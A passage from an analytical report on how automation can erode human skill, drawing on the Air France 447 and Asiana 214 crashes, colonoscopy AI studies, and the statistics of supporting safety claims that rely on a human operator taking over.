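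His earlier training may even have misled him. The two copilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions while learning to fly the Airbus A320. The sessions were at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is larger than at cruising altitude, and the pilots expected the warning. The BEA suggests that the pilot at the controls may have remembered a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off, and held it at an altitude where it made the stall worse.

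The BEA concluded that training did not make up for the lack of manual flying at high altitude, and that it limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills. The copilots had never trained for this task, so the finding is clearest about acquiring skills. The accident is strong evidence that a crew can meet every training requirement and still be unprepared, though only weak evidence that manual skills fade.

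The BEA's 41 recommendations included a request that EASA require regular exercises in recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude. It also wanted training scenarios to include surprise. Air France had already added a simulator session in summer 2009, with high-altitude flying, an approach to a stall and a landing without airspeed readings. Airbus recommended a high-altitude session to airlines that September. But the measures the BEA listed for EASA by July 2012 dealt with Pitot probes, icing and reconnecting the autopilot, not pilot training. In the United States, hand-flown exercises in stalls and loss of reliable airspeed became compulsory for airlines in 2019.

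It would be hard to tell from the accident record whether the new training worked. Within two weeks of the flight 447 crash, Air France had replaced that aircraft's model of airspeed probe on all its A330s and A340s, and EASA later banned the model from both types. If fewer accidents then followed a loss of airspeed readings, the better probes could be the reason rather than the training.

### Asiana 214 and the speed nobody was watching

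On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, crashed just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The crew had disconnected the autopilot for a visual approach, in which pilots judge their path mainly by looking at the runway. They expected the autothrottle to maintain airspeed, but it was in a mode that did not.

The crew did not notice this in time. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, the monitoring pilot remarked on the speed when the aircraft was 90 feet above the ground and flying at 110 knots. He added thrust to abandon the landing, but the aircraft could no longer climb away. Unlike on flight 447, no alarm alerted the crew that they needed to take over control of the speed.

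The pilot at the controls was making his first real visual approach without a glide slope, the radio beam that shows whether an aircraft is too high or too low. He found the prospect stressful, and his simulator practice had been unlike the actual approach. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet above the ground. As with flight 447, part of the problem was a skill the pilot had hardly practised, so the accident does not show that his skill had declined.

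Manual practice was also only one of several issues. The NTSB listed as contributing factors inadequate training in visual approaches, fatigue, poor communication, weak supervision by the instructor, and a complicated autothrottle and autopilot that Boeing and Asiana had explained inadequately. A pilot who had flown many approaches by hand might have checked the speed more often but still might have misunderstood the autothrottle.

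The NTSB recommended that Asiana change its automation policy to allow more manual flying, both in training and on ordinary flights. It also recommended that a more experienced instructor observe new instructors until they were proficient, and that crews turn off both flight directors on a visual approach if not following them. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, and it is unclear whether Asiana changed its policy.

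The crash also illustrates a risk of practising with passengers aboard. Nobody had chosen this approach as an exercise in manual flying, but the arrangement was similar, with one pilot flying an unfamiliar task by hand while another stood ready to step in. The second pilot was an instructor who had not supervised a trainee during his own instructor training, and he stepped in too late. An airline that encourages hand-flying relies on its monitoring pilots to step in in time.

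To measure the risk of manual flying practice, airlines would have to record whether a crew was deliberately practising when an incident began, and count the practice approaches that ended safely. Without that count, even a long list of incidents would not show whether practising is more dangerous than leaving the autopilot on.

### Why a share of accidents is not a risk

Investigators often describe how common a problem is by the share of accidents in which it occurred. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group, whose joint study preceded the FAA's 2022 circular, reviewed accidents and other safety data this way. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's 2016 audit, the group's 2013 report identified weaknesses in pilots' manual flying, awareness of speed and altitude, and reliance on automation.

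Such reviews show which errors occur in accidents, but not how likely an error is to cause one. In a 1994 study that the auditors cite, the NTSB found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents, or 84 per cent. That share would be alarming if crews made such errors on only 5 per cent of safe flights, but if they made them on 80 per cent, accident flights would hardly differ from ordinary ones in this respect. A high share was also more likely because the NTSB had selected accidents in which the crew played a part.

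Calculating how often manual flying goes wrong requires knowing how many times pilots flew by hand or took over from automation, including the times when nothing went wrong. The FAA did not have this figure in 2016.

The share of accidents that involve poor handling can also rise when pilots are no worse than before. Suppose an airline industry has 20 accidents involving poor handling and 50 with other causes in one decade, so that handling accounts for 29 per cent. If handling accidents stay at 20 in the next decade while better engines and warning systems reduce the others to 10, the share rises to 67 per cent.

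The BEA's study of other A330 and A340 crews who lost their airspeed readings in the cruise provides a partial comparison for flight 447. Many of those crews also failed to apply the procedure or doubted the stall warning, but they did not crash, so those mistakes alone were not enough to cause a crash. Flight 447 differed in its sustained climb, which suggests that controlling the flight path in the first minute is especially important.

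### Rudder inputs at one airline

Recorded flight data can avoid this problem because it includes flights on which nothing went wrong. Sunjoo Advani's company, IDT, analysed approaches at one large airline outside Europe. Halldale reported in December 2025 that, after disconnecting the autopilot, 25 to 30 per cent of the pilots began to use a significant amount of rudder, which swings the nose left or right. They moved it back and forth excessively, but the airline's systems did not necessarily flag their landings as bad.

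Advani also described a senior examiner who struggled to fly straight and level after switching off the automation. He said he had increasingly seen pilots create their own oscillations, in which each correction is too large or too late and causes the next deviation. Bainbridge described similar behaviour in operators whose manual skill had deteriorated.

Halldale took these observations as a sign that manual skills are degrading. The rudder data cannot show a decline, because the published account gives no figure for earlier years. The pilots may have learned the habit in training or brought it from another aircraft, and pilots 20 years ago may have had it too. The account also does not compare pilots who often fly by hand with those who rarely do. If those who often fly by hand used the rudder just as much, they would need better instruction, and more flying might only reinforce the habit.

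An airline could learn more by comparing the same pilots before and after a long absence, such as the lay-offs during the Covid-19 pandemic. It would have to separate the effect of the absence from the effect of any retraining they received before returning.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. These examinations happen every day and are easy to count, unlike serious takeovers in aviation.

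*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, as part of a larger trial, the AI was automatically switched on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI from about three months before and three months after the system's introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

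| Examinations | Number of patients | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unassisted detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of the original rate. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, but these more dangerous growths were too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful drop in detection.

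### Could something else explain the fall?

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced the AI. In comments published by Science Media Centre España, he suggested that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase as a possible confounder. They explain that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The figures cover only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. But the suspension could have changed which patients the doctors saw.

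Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would tend to reduce the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would tend to increase it. The fall remained after adjusting for both differences. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether examinations had become more hurried.

Lost skill alone does not easily explain the results with AI. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI assistance raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Yet these doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations with AI than they had before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance, or to a change in patients or working conditions that lowered detection whether or not doctors used AI. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated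 the benefit of AI. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, the unassisted groups in those trials may have performed unusually badly.

A few doctors also account for much of the fall. The five female doctors' detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest fall, of about 12 percentage points. As Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, people who do unusually well in one period are often partly lucky and score closer to the average in the next.

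Experts disagreed about how seriously to take the result. Ahmad of University College London called it the first real-world clinical evidence of skill erosion, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months.

His doubt is reasonable if losing skill means forgetting how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. But they may have changed how they searched. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when it is absent. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when AI assisted. In a study of mammograms, doctors detected less when they expected AI support.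 Such a change would be closer to complacency than to skill decay, and more practice might not fix it.

### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The experienced doctors had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

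| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group performed significantly differently from before they had used it. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent largely disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations, because doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the last period.

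For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. A lasting loss as large as the one in Poland is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The averages could also hide a short-lived loss, because most of these doctors did more than 100 examinations after the AI was removed, so a poor first week would barely affect their overall rate. A short-lived loss would fit the results of retention experiments, where the loss is greatest on the first attempt.

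Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the harm may disappear once people stop using the system. Two other differences might also explain why the studies' results differ. The experienced Norwegian doctors detected no more with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian measure also excluded the smallest growths, which might be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

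A study in Japan is harder to reconcile with the Polish result because its doctors also worked both with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025) followed one hospital for three years, with AI installed in half its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

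The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study had 53 doctors, nearly three times as many as the Polish study, and was not randomised. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve through experience, which could hide some harm from AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise this problem about both the Japanese study and their own. Budzyń and colleagues used a much shorter period, so gradual learning is less likely to have affected their result, but a temporary change such as the suspension of screening is more likely to have done so.

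*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Together, the three colonoscopy studies make a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely in doctors who continue to do some unassisted work. They do not rule out a smaller loss, or a temporary one while AI is in regular use. They also cannot show what would happen to doctors who used AI for every examination for years, because the doctors in Poland and Japan always did some without it.

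Trainees may respond differently because they have less skill to lose and are still learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that AI-assisted training improved the quality of doctors' later colonoscopies. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, found that programmers learned less with an AI assistant. However, the colonoscopy study included only six doctors and relied on existing records.

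### Scheduled work without AI

Some doctors have proposed a remedy much like the hand-back periods tested in the laboratory. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to monitor performance with and without AI separately. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic sessions without AI for trainees.

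Van de Sande and colleagues think doctors can lose some unaided skill without harm. If AI reliably finds growths, doctors may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this shift unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Monitoring results with and without AI separately would help reveal such a failure, since good results with AI can conceal poor results without it, as they did for Volz's students.

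Neither letter gives trial evidence that scheduled unassisted work preserves skill, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt it. Its doctors already worked without AI on assigned days, for nearly half their examinations. If AI caused the fall in detection, that much unassisted work did not prevent it. Detection might have fallen further with less unassisted work, but the study had no group that used AI all the time. The Norwegian and Japanese results do not show that unassisted work protects skill either, because it is unclear whether there was any harm to prevent.

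In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials with careful control groups. A trial of the remedy could randomly assign doctors to use AI for all, nine in ten or half of their examinations. After several months, the researchers would switch off the AI for everyone and compare detection rates from the first day. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 28 per cent from one of 22 per cent, they would need roughly 800 unassisted examinations in each group. In practice they would need more, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. The four Polish centres did almost 1,400 examinations in about three months, so a trial of this size is feasible.

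## What a safety claim about human takeover would need

A safety claim is a supported assertion that a system's risk is below a given level under given assumptions. If the system relies on a person to take over, one assumption is that the person will succeed often enough and soon enough. Serious takeovers are too rare to test this by counting cases, as hospitals can with colonoscopies, so the evidence has to combine test results, a model of how skill fades and records of practice.

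### The three factors in a successful takeover

The operator has to notice the problem, diagnose it and control the system by hand, all in the time available. The chance of success is therefore:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(diagnose, given noticing) × P(control, given diagnosis)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90. The takeover then succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Perfect manual control would raise this to 76 per cent, and perfect diagnosis would raise it to more than 85 per cent. An employer gains most from training that improves the weakest factor, and needs separate scores to identify it.

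| Remedy | Notice | Diagnose | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying on ordinary flights | Little effect | Little effect | Should rise |
| Simulator practice with unexpected faults | Little effect | Should rise | Should rise |
| Hand-back periods | May rise for a while | May rise slightly, if the operator knows the current situation better | Little effect, unless the operator practises the skills a takeover needs |
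| Adaptive automation | May rise, if the system gives work to an underloaded operator | Uncertain | May fall, if the system takes over the hardest work |

In the 1990s engine-gauge experiments, handing the task back to operators raised the share of problems they detected from about 35 to 62 per cent. If operators then diagnosed 80 per cent of the problems they detected and controlled 90 per cent of those they diagnosed (both figures are invented for illustration), overall success would rise from 25 to 45 per cent, a large improvement that would still leave more than half of all takeovers failing.

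Multiplying rates from separate experiments can mislead, because the factors depend on each other. A pilot who takes a minute to diagnose a fault has less height and speed left for recovery than one who takes ten seconds. In the 747 simulator, almost all the pilots diagnosed the false airspeed but still set off the stall warning. The formula also counts it as a failure when a pilot keeps the aircraft steady without ever identifying the fault, even though everyone on board may be safe. Testers should therefore also record what proportion of complete takeovers end safely and compare that figure with the product.

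### What a proof about the automation leaves open

Suppose engineers prove that an automated system hands over control at most once in 1,000 hours, always with ten seconds' warning. They assume that the operator succeeds 99 times in 100, and conclude that a takeover will fail at most once in 100,000 hours. If operators actually succeed 90 times in 100, the limit becomes once in 10,000 hours. The proof contains no mistake, but the system may be ten times as dangerous as the engineers believe. (These inputs are invented too.)

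The response time matters as much as the success rate, and an average response time isn't enough. If operators have ten seconds to take over, and their response times are normally distributed with a mean of eight seconds and a standard deviation of three, about a quarter will need more time than they have. However reliable the car, a proof that assumed drivers could take over within ten seconds would not apply to those in the Leeds simulator, who needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily.

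*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework in which a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. Assumptions about the operator would belong in the world model. The paper expects that the model will often have to include people, and suggests giving it a set of possible behaviours for each person, all of which the verifier must check. If the set includes an operator who never responds, the system has to be safe without one; otherwise, someone needs evidence that this case is rare enough to ignore. Because assumptions may hold only part of the time, Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts of the model while the system runs. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability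 at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each of 50 takeovers, the guaranteed probability is only about 60 per cent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority, but notes that they remain challenging to construct.

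### How many successful tests are enough

A run of tests without a failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. If n independent tests all succeed, the highest failure rate p that is compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the solution of:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

| Tests, all successful | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
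| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if all 16 pilots in the 747 simulator had handled a fault perfectly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one takeover in six. Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives a limit of 21 per cent for 16 tests because it uses a two-sided interval, which has a stricter upper limit. For more than 30 tests, 3/n is a good approximation of the one-sided limit, where n is the number of tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might think it could not happen.

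Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. Operators would also have to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If their true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, they would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 tests. At 1 in 4,300, they would still have only a 50 per cent chance of completing the tests without a failure.

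The tests must also be independent, which rules out counting repeated tests of the same people as separate evidence. Suppose an airline tests 100 pilots 30 times each, and the correlation between two results from the same pilot is 0.1. By the usual correction for grouped data, the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 770 independent ones, which supports a failure rate of about 1 in 260. Repeated tests would also stop surprising the pilots, probably after the first one. An airline with 1,500 pilots could instead give each of them one surprise test a year and reach 3,000 tests in two years, but it would still have tested each pilot twice.

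Realistic tests of whether pilots notice a failure would take the most simulator time, because they have to include the hours of uneventful flight that may come before a real failure. If each test needed four such hours before the fault, 3,000 tests would take 12,000 simulator hours for one type of fault.

Using the worst compatible figure for every factor to make up for small samples can make the overall estimate too pessimistic. With 16 successes out of 16 each for noticing, diagnosis and control, the lower limit for each factor is 83 per cent, and multiplying the three limits gives 57 per cent. Yet 16 complete takeovers without a failure support an overall success rate of at least 83 per cent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such attempts to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. They recommend using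 all available information and carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation. For takeovers, that information could include results from similar aircraft or less serious faults, but analysts would have to justify how similar they assume those cases are.

### The worst moment and the least practised operator

A test result describes operators at a certain time after practice, and a safety claim has to cover the months that follow. Suppose that the chance of a successful takeover t months after practice is:

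p(t) = 0.60 + 0.35e^(−t/12)

All three numbers are invented. Success starts at 0.95 immediately after practice and falls towards 0.60 if the operator never practises again. It is about 0.92 after one month and 0.81 after six. The table assumes that each practice session restores success to 0.95.

| Time between practice sessions | Average success | Success just before the next session |
|---|---|---|
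| 1 month | 94% | 92% |
| 3 months | 91% | 87% |
| 6 months | 88% | 81% |
| 12 months | 82% | 73% |

With practice every six months, the average failure rate is about 12 per cent, but it reaches 19 per cent just before the next session. The average is the right figure for predicting how many takeovers will fail over many years. A claim that every flight meets a minimum standard has to use the 19 per cent figure, because passengers can't choose a crew that has recently practised. If success must never drop below 90 per cent, operators in this example have to practise about every eight weeks. No schedule could support a claim of 96 per cent, because practice restores success only to 95 per cent. Reaching 96 would require better training, a longer warning or a simpler task.

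An average over all operators can also hide a poorly prepared minority. Suppose that nine in ten pilots practise monthly and the rest have not practised for two years. Average success is about 91 per cent, but the unpractised pilots succeed only 65 per cent of the time and account for almost two-fifths of the failures. Long-haul crews and pilots returning from leave could form such a group, so a claim for the whole airline should either hold for them too or exclude them until they have practised.

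To replace the invented curve with a real one, researchers would have to test operators at different times after practice. They would need about 150 operators at each time to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 92 per cent success at one month to 81 per cent at six. They would also need more test times to find out whether the decline levels off, and separate curves for noticing, diagnosis and control.

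### When practice costs more than it saves

Practice in live operation can itself cause accidents. It reduces overall risk if:

takeovers per year × reduction in failure probability > practice sessions per year × added risk per session

In an invented example, a pilot faces 0.01 takeovers a year, or one in a century, and 50 practice sessions a year reduce the chance of failing a takeover by 0.1. The practice then prevents 0.001 failures a year. For practice to prevent more failures than it causes, each of the 50 sessions must add a risk of less than 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000. This limit assumes that a failed takeover and a failure during practice do equal harm. If only one failed takeover in ten led to an accident, and every failure during practice did, the limit would be 2 in a million.

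Showing that live practice is this safe would be difficult. By the 3/n rule, a claim that the added risk is below 2 in 100,000 per session would require 150,000 sessions without an accident. An airline with 1,500 pilots who each practised 50 times a year would need two years to complete that many sessions.

Each further session also brings less benefit. In the decay model above, practising monthly instead of every six months raises average success by about 6 percentage points for ten extra sessions a year. At 0.01 takeovers a year, each extra session can add a risk of at most 6 in 100,000 before the risk outweighs the benefit. Going from monthly to weekly practice raises average success by only about 1 point for 40 more sessions, and the limit falls to about 3 in a million. The FAA's caution about quotas makes sense because a quota sets the amount of practice before anyone has measured its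 benefit or risk.

Simulator practice adds almost no risk of an accident, so this limit hardly constrains it. Its cost is mostly money and time.

### How nuclear analysts estimate human error

In human reliability analysis, nuclear engineers already estimate the probability that an operator will get a task wrong and include it in the risk calculation for the whole plant. Because they need an estimate even for tasks that haven't been tested enough, they usually start with a standard error rate and adjust it for conditions such as stress, available time and training.

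THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the oldest of the widely used methods. In a draft handbook describing the method for the NRC, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) drew two hypothetical curves for operators' ability to cope with emergencies. One shows the ability improving with continued regular practice, and the other shows it declining without practice. The time axis has no numbers, and they wrote that researchers would have to find the right practice intervals by experiment.

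Swain and Guttmann estimated that simulator recertification combined with at least monthly talk-throughs, in which operators explain step by step what they would do, would reduce error probabilities by a factor of 2 to 10. A failure rate of 10 per cent would therefore fall to between 1 and 5 per cent, a range too wide to support a precise claim. In an informal test, operators could explain in general terms how they would respond to an emergency, but were not always sure where the switches were. Swain and Guttmann considered their probabilities adequate for comparing procedures or equipment within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants, but a claim that takeovers fail less than once in 1,000 times needs greater accuracy.

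SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method, is a simpler successor. Analysts rate eight factors, including experience and training, and multiply a baseline error rate by the number assigned to each rating. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced where these numbers came from.

| Experience and training | Error rate for diagnosis | Error rate for action |
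|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% (×10) | 0.3% (×3) |
| Nominal | 1% | 0.1% |
| High | 0.5% (×0.5) | 0.05% (×0.5) |

The matching THERP multiplier for low training is only about 2. SPAR-H's multipliers of 10 and 3 come from expert judgement. Its halving for high training corresponds to THERP's estimate that skilled workers make half as many errors as novices. Because SPAR-H has only three training levels, its multiplier does not grow with each month since the last practice, so an analyst cannot use it to choose between practice every three months and every six.

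The standard rates are also based on much more time than a pilot may have. The 1 per cent for diagnosis comes from a THERP estimate for control-room staff who have 30 minutes to work out what is wrong. The estimate rises to 10 per cent if they have 20 minutes and to 100 per cent if they have only one. An airline could not apply the 1 per cent to an emergency like flight 447's. Boring and Blackman also caution that SPAR-H does not guarantee valid estimates, and according to the method's documentation, real factors may not combine by simple multiplication.

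The NRC developed a newer family of methods, IDHEAS, partly because the older ones relied on weak data. In the draft report *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) write that the resulting uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* describes the version for analysing events, which divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. This is close to the division into noticing, diagnosis and control. The method adjusts for 20 factors, including training, and separately calculates the chance that the operator runs out of time.

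The draft report collects its data from nuclear plants and simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. The quality of the data varies by factor. For automation whose workings operators cannot easily follow, the report found no figures from nuclear operation, but experiments suggested that detection errors become 1.25 to 3 times as common. In one of these experiments, air traffic controllers using a computer aid made errors in 11 per cent of conflicts, against 6 per cent when a display made the aid's workings clearer. Expert judgement can differ widely from experimental results. Experts' estimates of the effect of strong, cold winds on offshore work were about ten times what experiments had measured, although the experiments may have used milder conditions.

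The NRC published the data report, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in January 2025 and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* that July. Anyone using the training data to support a claim about takeovers would have to check whether the underlying studies tested people after a known time without practice. Studies that only compared trained people with untrained people would not show how quickly the benefit of training fades.

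Researchers can check these methods by comparing predictions with what crews do. The NRC has run such a study in the simulator at Halden, Norway, covering nine actions after a steam generator tube rupture and four after a loss of feedwater. A study that tested a multiplier for recency would have to include crews who had gone different lengths of time without practice.

### Keeping the claim up to date

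An accurate estimate can become wrong when conditions change. An airline may hire less experienced pilots or cut simulator time, and a software update may make failures rarer or harder to recognise. Swain and Guttmann wanted the NRC's on-site inspectors to test operators periodically, partly because the prospect of a test would motivate plants to provide practice. A modern programme could have several parts:

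- **Unannounced tests.** Instructors add an unexpected fault to an ordinary simulator session and score noticing, diagnosis, control and response time. They choose operators at random, with extra tests for those who have practised least.
- **Practice records.** The employer tracks how long each operator has gone without practising each skill, and removes anyone over the limit from duties that depend on it.
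- **Thresholds set in advance.** The employer and regulator agree beforehand on which results support the claim and which end it.
- **New tests after changes.** A major change to the automation, displays, training or working hours leads to a new round of tests, even if the last results were good.

Suppose an airline claims that at least 90 per cent of takeovers succeed, and tests 100 pilots. Four failures or fewer would support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. The airline might withdraw the claim after ten or more failures, and test more pilots after five to nine. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of withdrawing the claim by mistake. If the rate had risen to 15 per cent, it would have about a 94 per cent chance of withdrawing the claim after the first 100 tests.

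The same programme would be far too small to monitor a claim of 1 failure in 1,000. If the rate rose tenfold, to 1 in 100, the airline would still have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures in 100 tests. Bland calculates that it takes 229 tests to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing a 1-in-100 event. An airline could get earlier warning by tracking response times, since they may lengthen before takeovers start to fail.

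If the employer withdraws the claim, it has to change how the system operates. It could add a second operator, restrict the automation to conditions in which it can stop safely, or suspend the service until operators have retrained and passed new tests. It should choose among these in advance, because managers who discover that withdrawing the claim would ground a fleet have a strong reason to explain away bad results. Pilots also need to know that the tests will not lead to punishment, because fear of punishment already discourages some of them from flying by hand.
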